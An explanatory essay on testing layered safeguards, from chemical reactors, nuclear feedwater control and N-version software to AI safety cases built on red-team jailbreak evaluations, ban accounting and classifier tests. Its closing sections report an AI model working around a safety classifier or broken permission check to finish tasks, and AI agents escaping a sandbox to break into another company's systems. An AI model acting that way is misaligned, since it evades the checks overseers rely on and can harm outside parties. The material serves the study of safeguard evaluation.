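A dynamic event tree combines branching with a physical simulation that calculates temperature, pressure and liquid level from moment to moment. When conditions should trigger a safeguard, the run splits into copies, one for each thing the safeguard might do. Each copy continues from the same physical state, with its own probability, until conditions should trigger another safeguard or the run ends.

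For the chemical reactor, suppose the cooling has failed and the operator has not restored it. The following numbers are hypothetical. At 4 minutes, the temperature reaches the trip's setting and the run splits into three:

- The trip acts at once, with probability 0.97. The solvent stops the runaway, and the pressure never reaches the relief valve's setting. The relief valve receives no demand, so this run does not split again.
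- The trip acts 2 minutes late, with probability 0.02. By then the mixture is so hot that the solvent only slows the reaction. At 9 minutes, the pressure reaches the relief valve's setting, and the run splits according to whether the valve opens.
- The trip does not act, with probability 0.01. The pressure rises faster and reaches the relief valve's setting at 7 minutes, where this run also splits.

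The relief valve fails to open one time in a hundred on either path, but when it does open, the result depends on what is in the vessel.

| Trip | Relief valve | Result of the simulation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | Receives no demand | The mixture cools | 0.97 |
| Acts 2 minutes late | Opens | Liquid and gas overwhelm the valve, and the vessel bursts | 0.0198 |
| Acts 2 minutes late | Stays shut | The vessel bursts | 0.0002 |
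| Does not act | Opens | Gas escapes and the vessel survives | 0.0099 |
| Does not act | Stays shut | The vessel bursts | 0.0001 |

The total probability of a burst is 0.0201. In a conventional tree, the analyst would have to score the late trip as either a success or a failure. Scoring it as a success gives a burst probability of 0.0001. Scoring it as a failure looks cautious but gives only 0.0003, because the tree then relies on a relief valve that cannot cope with a late trip. In this example a late trip is worse than no trip, and an analyst would be unlikely to guess that without simulating it.

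Once the analyst has found the problem by simulation, the same five paths can be drawn as an ordinary event tree. But someone first had to choose a 2-minute delay as a case worth running, and a 30-second delay might have been harmless. Adding more delays quickly increases the number of runs. Ten splits with three outcomes each give 59,049 runs, and analysts usually have to stop following paths once their probability becomes very small. The result also depends on how accurately the simulation models the liquid swelling and flowing through the vent.

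### The NRC's feedwater benchmark

After nuclear plants began replacing analogue controls with digital ones, the NRC in 2006 reviewed concerns that ordinary event trees and fault trees might miss interactions between digital controls and the plant. The agency then sponsored a trial of two dynamic methods. A 2007 NRC report defined the test system, and the NRC's *A Benchmark Implementation of Two Dynamic Methodologies for the Reliability Modeling* (2009) gives the full results.

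The system controls the water level in a steam generator, the vessel where heat from the reactor boils water to drive the turbine. It has a main computer, a backup computer, and controllers for a pump and two valves. It should keep the water within about 5 centimetres of a set level, and the researchers counted the system as failed if the water rose more than 76 centimetres above that level or fell more than 61 centimetres below it. They modelled a 24-hour manoeuvre in which the reactor's power rises from 70 to 78 per cent over eight hours, stays there for eight hours, and returns to 70 per cent over the last eight.

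Two teams worked separately. One used the dynamic flowgraph methodology, which divides each quantity into a few ranges, links causes to effects with decision tables, and works backwards from a bad outcome. The other combined a Markov model with a simulator of the steam generator. For each starting water level and combination of faults, the simulator calculated whether the level would end up too high, too low or within limits.

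Both teams found that the most likely cause of failure was a stuck main feedwater valve. If it sticks while power is rising, too little water gets through and the level falls. If it sticks later, it lets in too much water when power comes down, and the level rises. The timing also determines which safeguard is called on first. A low level shuts down the reactor first and then the turbine, whereas a high level stops the turbine first, to protect it from water carried over with the steam.

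| Outcome | Flowgraph method | Markov model |
|---|---|---|
| Water too low during the power increase | 0.00042 | 0.00042 |
| Water too high | 0.00067 | 0.00074 |

The flowgraph team's first estimate of the probability of high water was only 0.00033, because the team had looked for faults during the last eight hours and left out valves that stuck while power was steady. Extending the search by one step doubled the result. The final agreement between the two teams supports the mathematics, but it is weak evidence that the probabilities are right, because both teams used the same failure data and the same description of the steam generator.

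A hand calculation also reproduces the main result. The valve sticks at a rate of about 0.000042 an hour. This gives a probability of 0.00034 for the eight hours when sticking leads to low water, and 0.00067 for the sixteen hours when it leads to high water. An event tree with one branch for the rising period and another for the rest would therefore have captured most of the risk, provided the analyst knew that the same fault had opposite effects at different times.

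### Too many states and too little data

The full Markov model would have had 92,160 combinations of component states. The team reduced these to 3,000 by merging states with similar effects on the water level. Merging can change the apparent causes of failure. The second most important cause of high water was a frozen computer signal in the Markov model, but a fault in the valve controller in the flowgraph method. According to the NRC report, the frozen signal was a merged state that combined several smaller causes, which the flowgraph method had listed separately.

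Both teams also used eight-hour time steps. Steps of that length suit a slow change in reactor power, but they cannot distinguish a power failure at the moment of a pipe break from one 30 seconds later. Shorter steps would have increased the computation considerably. The flowgraph software ran for up to about 72 hours to search back through two steps, and its developers hoped to reach three or four on a desktop computer of the time. Computers are faster now, but the number of combinations can multiply with each added step, so the extra speed allows only a limited increase in detail.

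The data were a more serious limitation. To estimate how the computers fail, researchers at the University of Virginia introduced faults into them and recorded whether the computers detected the faults and recovered. These experiments did not cover software design errors, permanent hardware faults or common-cause failures, any of which might matter more than the order in which a valve and a controller fail. Common causes accounted for most of the joint failure probability in the earlier two-valve example, so a detailed timing model that left them out would have refined only the smaller part of the estimate.

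### Hard reviews and small changes in total risk

A reviewer can follow an event tree on paper, but reviewing a dynamic model means checking the simulator, the time steps, the merged states and the software. The NRC report acknowledges that a Markov model takes much more technical knowledge to build than conventional trees, and the software for it existed only as a research prototype. The team responded to complaints about effort by saying that analysts can reuse a dynamic model. They examined both high and low water with the same model, whereas analysts using conventional trees have to start again for each outcome. Reuse helps an organisation that runs many similar plants, but not a site with one unusual reactor.

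The effort might be worthwhile if it uncovered large risks, but the NRC's Markov study described the overall effect of the controller's failures as modest. The team found 7,740 sequences that led to low water, three of which made up 98 per cent of the probability. The researchers then added the controller's failures to an existing risk model of the plant. In the event tree for a turbine shutdown, the existing sequences, in which the feedwater system failed for other reasons, contributed about 1.3 core-damage accidents per million years. The new sequences added about 0.2, an increase of about 16 per cent.

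That figure is only a demonstration, because the researchers applied probabilities from the power manoeuvre to a plant whose turbine had just stopped, when the controls would operate in a different mode. The size of the effect also depends on where the controller's failure enters the model. When the researchers treated it as the initiating event, the same failures led to about 26 core-damage accidents in a million years, assuming the plant repeated the manoeuvre every day. A conventional study would also have counted some loss of feedwater as an initiating event, so not all of that risk was new.

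Critics of dynamic methods asked for a "smoking gun", a significant risk that conventional analysis had missed. The NRC report did not claim to have found one, but argued that the new sequences might still be important because nobody had a validated way to calculate the risk from digital systems. This is a fair reason not to dismiss them, but it does not show that the model was worth the effort. The decisive test would be to analyse one system both ways and compare the results, and the report said that no conclusive comparison of that kind existed. The agency had also commissioned a conventional study, *Modeling a Digital Feedwater Control System Using Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2009), but the two projects ran in parallel and were not designed for direct comparison.

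The NRC team recommended dynamic methods only for systems whose behaviour requires them, such as controllers with memory or with long delays between a fault and its effect, and never for a whole plant. For two safeguards, the race calculation is a quick way to decide whether a more detailed model is needed. An analyst can calculate the failure probability for the shortest and longest plausible delays, and if the protection is adequate in both cases, the detailed model may be unnecessary. This shortcut is unsafe when an intermediate delay could be the worst case, as with the trip that did more harm by acting late than by not acting. The analyst should therefore run the physical simulation for at least a few intermediate delays before relying on the two extremes.

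## Testing safeguards separately and testing them together

Engineers get many of the delays and failure rates in a timing model from tests. But a test of one safeguard holds fixed many of the conditions that another safeguard could change. Engineers can test more of the sequence at once, but such tests cost more, so sites run fewer of them. Measuring the rate of a rare joint failure takes a very large number of these tests.

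### What a proof test establishes

A proof test is a periodic check for failures that would otherwise stay hidden until a demand. For the chemical reactor's trip, a technician might feed a false high-temperature signal into the logic unit and confirm that the feed valve shuts and the solvent valve opens. If the trip fails at a constant rate λ and technicians test it at intervals of T, a failure stays hidden for half an interval on average, so

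PFD ≈ λT/2

A trip that fails 0.02 times a year and gets a test every year has a PFD of 0.01.

This formula assumes that the test reveals every kind of failure. The false signal bypasses the temperature sensor, so the test would miss a sensor coated in polymer. Suppose a tenth of the trip's failures are of this kind and stay hidden until the site replaces the sensor after ten years. They contribute 0.1 × 0.02 × 10/2, or 0.01, to the PFD, which nearly doubles to 0.019.

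Even a test that covered every part would apply only to the conditions at the time. When the trip is tested, the vessel is probably cool and at normal pressure, and the standby cooling pump is off. In a real runaway, the operator may already have started the pump, and pressure in the vessel may keep the solvent out. An engineer can look for such differences by listing the test conditions beside those the earlier safeguards would leave.

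### Testing a chain in sections

While a plant is running, technicians often have to test a safeguard in sections, because an end-to-end test would shut the plant down. One test of the trip might run from the sensor to the logic unit's output, and another from that output to the valves. The sections have to overlap. If the first test stops at the logic unit's output terminal and the second starts at the valves' relay, both can pass even when the wire between the terminal and the relay is cut.

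In July 1994 the owner of the Fermi 2 nuclear plant in Michigan found a gap in its tests of the circuits that start the plant's heat-removal pumps. One procedure covered the electrical part of the circuit and another covered the instruments, but neither covered the conductors joining them. The procedures also omitted a check that a pump's circuit breaker would stay open while the supply voltage was too low. Later that year the owner found that technicians had not separately tested the several paths by which the emergency cooling logic could start a diesel generator.

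The NRC had been warning plants about incomplete tests since 1988, but similar problems kept appearing. Its *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (Generic Letter 96-01, 1996) asked every plant owner to compare circuit drawings with test procedures and make sure the tests covered every part of the circuits, including parallel paths, interlocks and bypasses. The agency estimated that each response would take about 2,000 hours.

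The letter is better evidence of incomplete testing than of unreliable circuits. In most cases, the circuits worked when technicians tested them as the rules required. The NRC staff thought the tests had probably missed only very small portions of the circuits, and they knew of no event in which such a gap had left a safety system unavailable. They were concerned that a fault in an untested section could stay hidden for a long time.

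### Triggering the whole sequence

An integrated test triggers the first response and lets the others follow. Nuclear plants commonly run one during refuelling shutdowns to test the response to a loss of off-site power combined with an emergency-cooling signal. Technicians disconnect the safety equipment from off-site power and simulate the signal. They check that the pumps disconnect, that the diesel generator starts and takes over the supply, and that the sequencer restarts the pumps in order. They also measure how well the generator's voltage holds up as each pump starts, which they could not learn by testing the generator and the pumps separately.

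The result depends on the order of events the technicians choose. If they cut the power and send the signal at the same time, a plant with Surry's delayed-power-loss flaw could still pass. To find the flaw, they would have to start the pumps on off-site power and then disconnect it.

An integrated test can also miss a fault that testing each section separately would reveal. If a diesel generator has two independent ways to start and one has failed, the generator will still start and the test will pass. A plant therefore needs both kinds of test.

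Different contractors often install the building systems that have to work together in a fire. The installer of a smoke damper, a flap that closes an air duct, would check that it closes but might not test the detector that triggers it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *New NFPA Standard Goes the Distance*. *Integrated Fire Protection and Life Safety System Testing* (2026), a bulletin from the University of California, San Francisco, notes that a kitchen hood's fire suppression system and the building's alarm panel can each pass their acceptance tests without anyone showing that a discharge at the hood sends a signal to the panel.

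The National Fire Protection Association, a US standards body, wrote NFPA 4 to close this gap. NFPA says it outlines test scenarios that confirm the operation, interaction and coordination of multiple systems. It grew out of a recommended practice issued in 2012 and became a standard in 2015, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *The benefits of integrated fire protection and life safety system testing*. NFSA's *NFPA 4, a new world of integration testing is here…* lists five model codes whose 2018 editions require some building owners to comply with it. When the standard was new, its mandatory text was only seven pages long and gave a framework instead of instructions for each test, so somebody still has to decide which combinations of systems to trigger.

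Technicians normally test fire safeguards with a simulated fire, which can confirm that a detector closes the damper. But researchers needed full-scale fires to discover that sprinklers can keep a roof vent shut by cooling the gas beneath it.

The chemical reactor's owner could run an intermediate test by filling the vessel with water, heating it to the trip's setting and letting the safeguards respond. This would show whether the standby cooling chills the trip's sensor and whether the added liquid clears the alarm too soon. But the water would not give off gas as a runaway reaction does, so the owner would still have to calculate whether the relief valve can release the gas fast enough.

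### How many trials a claim needs

A wiring error may show up in the first integrated test, but a failure that happens once in thousands of demands probably won't. If a safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. The table shows how many trials without a failure are needed to support a claim.

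| Claimed failure rate, at most | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

A single failure in 300 trials would raise the 95 per cent bound from 1 in 100 to about 1.6 in 100.

Multiplying the failure rates of separately tested safeguards is tempting because it takes far fewer trials than testing the safeguards together. After 300 trials of each of two safeguards without a failure, an analyst can claim that each fails less than once in 100 demands, and multiplying gives a joint failure rate below 1 in 10,000. This takes 600 trials, whereas testing the joint claim directly takes 30,000. But multiplying assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Without that assumption, the 600 trials support only a joint failure rate below 1 in 100, because the two safeguards cannot fail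 together more often than either fails alone.

A nuclear plant that runs its combined test every 18 months completes 20 tests in 30 years. Even if all 20 succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 14 per cent. Software is easier to test because a computer can generate the demands. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, completed a test on the scale of the table's last column.

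Even software testing is too slow to support the most demanding claims. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flying hours, and supporting that figure directly would take some 340,000 years of failure-free testing. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level either.

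The trials also have to resemble real demands in kind and proportion, and 300 repetitions of one demand do not count as 300 independent trials. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the conservative approach after a software change is to treat the changed software as a new program and start counting again. In a joint test, a change to either safeguard would restart the count.

### Deliberate faults and hard demands

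Engineers can reduce the number of trials through fault injection, which means causing the rare event themselves by breaking something on purpose and watching how the rest of the system responds. Suppose they disable the reactor's trip and subject the relief valve to 30 simulated runaways. If the valve works every time, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in no more than about one in ten such runaways. Multiplying this by the trip's PFD of 0.01 gives a joint failure rate of at most 0.001.

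But the engineers probably disabled the trip by disconnecting a wire, which leaves the relief valve clean. In service, the polymer that disables the trip would also plug the valve. The injected fault leaves out this shared cause, so their estimate is too low. It might have been too high if they had chosen only the most damaging faults they could think of.

Testing only hard demands causes a bias that is easier to correct. In the earlier example, where one runaway in ten was fast, the trip and the relief valve would fail together in about one in 1,200 demands overall but about one in 120 fast ones. An engineer who tests only fast runaways will therefore see about ten times as many joint failures in the same number of tests. To estimate the rate for all demands, the engineer has to multiply the measured rate by the share of runaways that are fast. If the engineer assumes that share is one in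 ten when it is one in five, the corrected estimate will be half what it should be.

Testers sometimes select demands that have already defeated one safeguard. A second safeguard's failure rate on those demands is its probability of failing given that the first has failed, and an analyst should not report it as the second safeguard's PFD.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Researchers can test directly whether software failures are independent, because a computer can run a program a million times. In N-version programming, separate programmers write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

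Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Before being accepted into the experiment, each had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

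The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

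The published tables also show that a backup's usefulness depends heavily on which program it is paired with. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them too. Program 20 would have been useless as a backup for program 8, although it was correct on 99.9 per cent of all inputs. Program 22 would have been a much better backup, because it failed together with program 8 on only 36 inputs. But program 22 had the worst separate test results of the 27 programs, so someone choosing between the two on those results would have picked program 20.

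Four of the programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Having several programs still helped. A single program failed on 0.0007 of inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 0.00004. But according to Littlewood and colleagues, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

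### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said that the programming process was casual, the testing was inadequate and the problem was too small for the programs to differ much. They contrasted it with their own experiment, which produced six flight-control programs in six languages. Among 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

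In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had not published failure rates. In the team's own counts, identical faults made up two of the 82 found before acceptance but two of the 11 found afterwards. The numbers are very small, but they fit the idea that testing removes individual mistakes more easily than shared ones.

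Knight and Leveson answered the objection about the size of the problem by pointing out that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long because it prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. Their most persuasive answer was a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group tested 20 programs written by a method similar to UCLA's and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

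Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is true of a program that has to keep an aircraft flying, but some systems can respond safely to a disagreement. A Swedish railway system ran two programs and turned its signals red whenever their outputs differed. This would not help much with a reactor trip, because if both programs missed a runaway, their outputs would match.

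Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs. Their programmers were students, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. A better development process might reduce coincident failures, but Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled experiment showing that it did.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together even if their authors work entirely separately. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a specification, and let θ(x) be the fraction that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x. Two programs chosen at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

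P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Both programs now share one pattern of difficulty, so the variance replaces the covariance in the earlier formula for two reactor channels. Because a variance is never negative, the pair's average probability of failing together is at least as high as the simple product, and equals it only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 99 per cent of inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while the other 1 per cent are hard and a tenth of programs fail on each. A program then fails on one input in 1,000 on average, and multiplying two programs' failure rates gives one joint failure in a million inputs. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, because the first program fails only on hard inputs, where the second program fails one time in ten.

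How far the programs are from failing independently depends on how much difficulty varies between inputs, not on how rarely they fail. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for programs that fail on two inputs in 10,000, using an assumed pattern of difficulty. Keeping the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion inputs would take 17 programs, whereas five would be enough if they failed independently. Adding programs can make a voting system worse if there are inputs on which most programs fail.

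Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B,

P(both fail) = (average θ_A) × (average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

As with the reactor channels, it helps if each method is strong where the other is weak. Suppose the hard inputs form two equal groups. Programs written by method A fail on 18 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second, and those written by method B do the reverse. Each program still fails on an average of one input in 1,000 overall. Two programs written by method A fail together on 164 inputs in a million, while a mixed pair fails together on 36. Mixing the methods removes more than three-quarters of the joint failures, but the rate is still 36 times the one in a million expected if the programs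 failed independently.

There is little evidence that real methods differ this much. Littlewood and colleagues report that the covariance was positive in the data from the 27 programs and negative in an experiment with deliberately seeded errors, which they call rather contrived. Littlewood showed in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that deliberately different hardware designs could in theory benefit in the same way. These formulas describe averages over everything that teams might have built. A particular pair can be far better or worse than average, as the possible pairings with program 8 were, so engineers still have to test the pair they have.

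Separate development can also weaken other protections. Airbus used diverse flight-control software, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, who catch mistakes in the requirements by talking to each other. Writing several versions also used to be expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. If one model writes every version, they may all tend to fail on the same inputs. Engineers could check this by running the versions on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together.

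## How AI safety cases evaluate safeguards one at a time

AI developers can test their safeguards far more often than a plant owner can, because sending a model another request costs very little. They still assess some safeguards separately. Account bans, for example, would keep interrupting tests of the other safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) explains how a developer could measure bans separately and combine the results. The paper, written partly by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a hypothetical developer, so it does not show that any real service is safe.

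### Six safeguards and one argument

The safety case is about an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Several of the safeguards are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an assistant to answer requests it should refuse.

| Safeguard | What it does | How the developer evaluates it |
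|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the assistant to decline harmful requests | In the main evaluation |
| Input and output classifiers | Block harmful requests and answers, and log each incident | In the main evaluation |
| Vulnerability patching | Retrains the assistant and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks | In the main evaluation, on a changed schedule |
| Account bans | Suspend, warn and then ban users who keep making suspicious requests | Counted in the main evaluation, but their cost is measured separately |
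| Identity checks | Make it harder for a banned user to open another account | In the separate ban evaluation |
| Jailbreak bounty | Pays people who report jailbreaks | Supplies examples for patching, and its participants can join the testing |

The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk from one class of misuse above a set threshold. To support it, experts argue that the assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one route. The developer must then show that the estimated risk on that route is below the threshold and will stay there for the next month. The developer also promises to correct any dangerous rise within a month and to keep the safeguards in place.

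The one-month response time matters because more people look for jailbreaks once an assistant is public. In an example simulation, a jailbreak that works on every request suddenly defeats the safeguards. The risk takes three months to pass the threshold because novices work slowly even with the assistant's help, so a one-month response is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is difficult to make when a few requests could cause serious harm or harm could follow within days, because patches and corrections would arrive too late.

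### What a guardrail should be independent of

The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announced a study of AI guardrails, asked whether the idea of guardrails is too simple and whether safety engineering could offer more specific ways to control risk. AI safety cases could usefully borrow the requirement in layer of protection analysis (LOPA) that each layer be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers.

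The six safeguards would not meet this requirement. Refusal training is part of the assistant, so the model that might give a harmful answer is also the one that has to decline. Bans and patching rely largely on incidents that the classifiers log. If the classifiers miss a request, it does not count towards a ban, and it cannot inform the next patch unless someone reports the jailbreak. An analyst who multiplied six separate failure rates would therefore count the classifiers' effect more than once.

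Clymer and colleagues avoid this mistake by testing most of the safeguards together and measuring how much effort it takes to defeat them, instead of estimating a failure rate for each one.

### Testing with the bans switched off

In the main evaluation, a red team (people whose job is to defeat the safeguards) tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests written by experts. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an assistant without safeguards would give. The developer records how many requests each red team member has gotten fulfilled after a given amount of time spent evading safeguards.

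The developer leaves the testers' accounts open because real bans would reduce the time they spend looking for jailbreaks and make the results vary more. Whenever a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds time to their score. This makes their result worse, so testers still have a reason to avoid bans.

A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks after a ban. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the team cannot use. The developer has to do this only once for a given set of identity checks. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a practical reason for dividing the work: evaluating all the safeguards at once is often difficult.

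Suppose a tester spends 10 hours getting a set of requests answered and would have been banned twice. If the second team finds that each ban costs 5 hours, the total is

10 + (2 × 5) = 20 hours

The developer then estimates how this effort changes the risk. If a user makes r requests at a rate of Q a day, the requests take r/Q days on an assistant without safeguards. Safeguards add a further time E(r), so the user reaches the same chance of success after

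r/Q + E(r)

Suppose a novice needs 60 answers and can use three a day, which takes 20 days. The 20 hours of extra effort come to two and a half working days, so the novice now needs 22.5 days. That is a delay of only an eighth, and it reduces the risk only if some people would give up because of it. Experts therefore also have to estimate how long people are willing to keep trying. The yearly risk is

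R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how the time people spend is distributed. The assistant's contribution is this risk minus the risk if nobody had access to the assistant.

### When the hours do not add up

The number of bans comes from the main evaluation, so the method accounts for how often the other safeguards lead to a ban. But it leaves out how a ban affects what the user does next. The risk model assumes that people make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and only take longer. The invented cases below all start from the 20-hour estimate.

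| What happens after a ban | Actual effort | Estimate of effort | Estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user gives up after the first ban | Never succeeds | Too low | Too high |
| The second ban costs 8 hours because the checks have become stricter | 23 hours | Too low | Too high |
| The second ban costs only 1 hour because the user has learned from the first | 16 hours | Too high | Too low |
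| The user becomes more careful, works 3 hours longer and avoids the second ban | 18 hours | Too high | Too low |
| A patch arrives while the user is banned, and 4 hours of work have to be repeated | 24 hours | Too low | Too high |

Overestimating the effort is the dangerous error because it makes the assistant look safer than it is. The testers in the main evaluation also have a reason to become more careful, so the fourth case is a problem only if a real ban changes behaviour more than a notional one does.

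In the last case, two safeguards interact. A ban delays the user, which gives the developer more time to patch the jailbreak. If patches arrive every 24 hours and the user starts at a random point between them, the chance of meeting a patch is 10/24, or 42 per cent, within 10 hours and 83 per cent within 20 hours. Adding 10 hours to a tester's score does not account for this higher chance of a patch, so the developer would also have to move the patching clock forward by 10 hours.

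Using separate teams can also hide a correlation between the effort users need and the time they take to recover from a ban, just as averages hide the correlation when some demands are hard for every safeguard. Suppose half of users need 5 hours of effort and 2.5 hours to recover from each ban, while the other half need 15 hours and 7.5 hours. With two bans each, the fast users take 10 hours in total and the slow ones take 30, so the average is still 20. If everyone gives up after 12 hours, the fast half succeed. But an analyst who adds the average recovery time of 10 hours to each person's effort gets totals of 15 and 25 hours, and concludes that nobody succeeds. The developer could detect the correlation by having some of the same people take part in both evaluations.

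Some of the paper's other choices make the estimate more cautious. The testers should be more skilled than the average novice, and they may start with the easiest requests, while a real user needs answers in a useful order. These choices could outweigh the errors in adding the hours, but the method measures neither effect. As evidence for the ban estimate, the paper cites a competent, well-motivated second red team and experts who have allowed for illegal methods. This supports the 5 hours but does not show that they can simply be added to the 10.

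### Changing when a patch arrives

Clymer and colleagues do correct explicitly for one triggered response, the developer's daily patching of newly found jailbreaks during deployment. A real novice with a working jailbreak might get only three useful answers before the next patch, because they spend the rest of the day on other parts of the attempt. A tester works only on the requests and could get answers to all 60 in that time. Patching daily during the test would therefore make the safeguards look much weaker than they would be against a real user.

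The developer corrects for this by applying a patch during the test after 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first, so that the tester encounters the patch after about as many answers as a real user would. As with Surry's electrical flaw, the test has to reproduce when the response occurs in the sequence.

The paper calls the change conservative because experts judge that novices cannot benefit from more than three answers a day. But more frequent patching makes the safeguards stronger in the test than in deployment. If a novice could actually use ten answers a day, the tester would face a patch after three answers while a real user got all ten, and the estimated risk would be too low.

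During the test, the developer must also patch jailbreaks using only the information it would have in deployment, which comes from the output classifiers, reports on the internet and the bounty. If the graders told the developer about every jailbreak that worked for a tester, it could patch some that would have gone unnoticed in deployment.

When jailbreaks are rare, a test may contain too few patches to show how well patching works. The paper suggests evaluating patching separately by making several variations of each jailbreak found and giving them to different members of the red team. This produces more results from each discovery, but variations of the same jailbreak are not independent trials.

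### Anthropic's tests with safeguards on and off

Developers publish their test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards and is available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer and is for approved users.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's cyberattack ability with all safeguards off. In one test, the model developed working exploits from known browser flaws in 245 of 250 trials. Testing without safeguards is the right way to find out how much harm they have to prevent, but it provides no evidence of how well they prevent it.

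Anthropic did not report the same tests for Fable 5.1. In that version, a probe reads the model's internal activity and passes anything that looks related to cyberattacks to a classifier, which helps determine whether it is blocked. If it is, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over on most interfaces. Because the classifiers fired consistently in every cyber test, Anthropic inferred that Fable 5.1 would perform almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does.

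That reasoning works for the requests the classifiers flag. If they miss one, the stronger model answers it, so the reasoning also depends on how often someone can deliberately cause a miss. Anthropic tested this separately. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and did not obtain a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers obtained one by also using a second, less capable model.

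Anthropic also uses an automated attacker that learns when a request has been blocked and can choose its next request accordingly, which is more realistic than sending a fixed list of requests. The card's description of these robustness tests does not mention account bans, so it is unclear how many attempts a real user could make before losing access.

For its general tests of harmful requests, Anthropic switched off the real-time probes and later monitoring that it uses in service. Without standing instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 per cent of single harmful requests. On the company's consumer website, where standing instructions tell the model how to handle such requests, the figure was 99.53 per cent, so the failure rate fell from 5.33 to 0.47 per cent. These results measure the instructions and the model's training together, but they don't show how the switched-off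 safeguards would handle the remaining 0.47 per cent, which may be unusually hard for them too.

The clearest test of a changed condition is an audit of the full system. When a classifier fires, it can end the conversation or transfer it to another model, which must continue from what the user and the first model have already written. Anthropic ran about 720 simulated investigations of Fable 5.1 with all the classifiers and transfers switched on. Transfers went to Opus 4.8 after cyber-related blocks and to Claude Opus 5 after blocks related to biology or AI research.

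Transferring conversations to another model caused minor regressions on several measures of behaviour. Anthropic's explanation is that the replacement model can be less aligned, meaning less reliable at behaving as its developer intends. The replacement is also less capable, so its mistakes may do less harm. A reviewer could test this explanation by giving the replacement model the same conversations from the beginning. If it behaved better than it did after a transfer, the transfer itself would be part of the problem.

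Safeguards can also change how the model behaves. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety classifier or a broken permission check to finish a user's task. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs. Unlike a chemical reaction, an AI agent sometimes looks for another route when it is blocked, so testers need to observe what it does next.

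### OpenAI's alerts and pauses

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff should pause the activity unless they can determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

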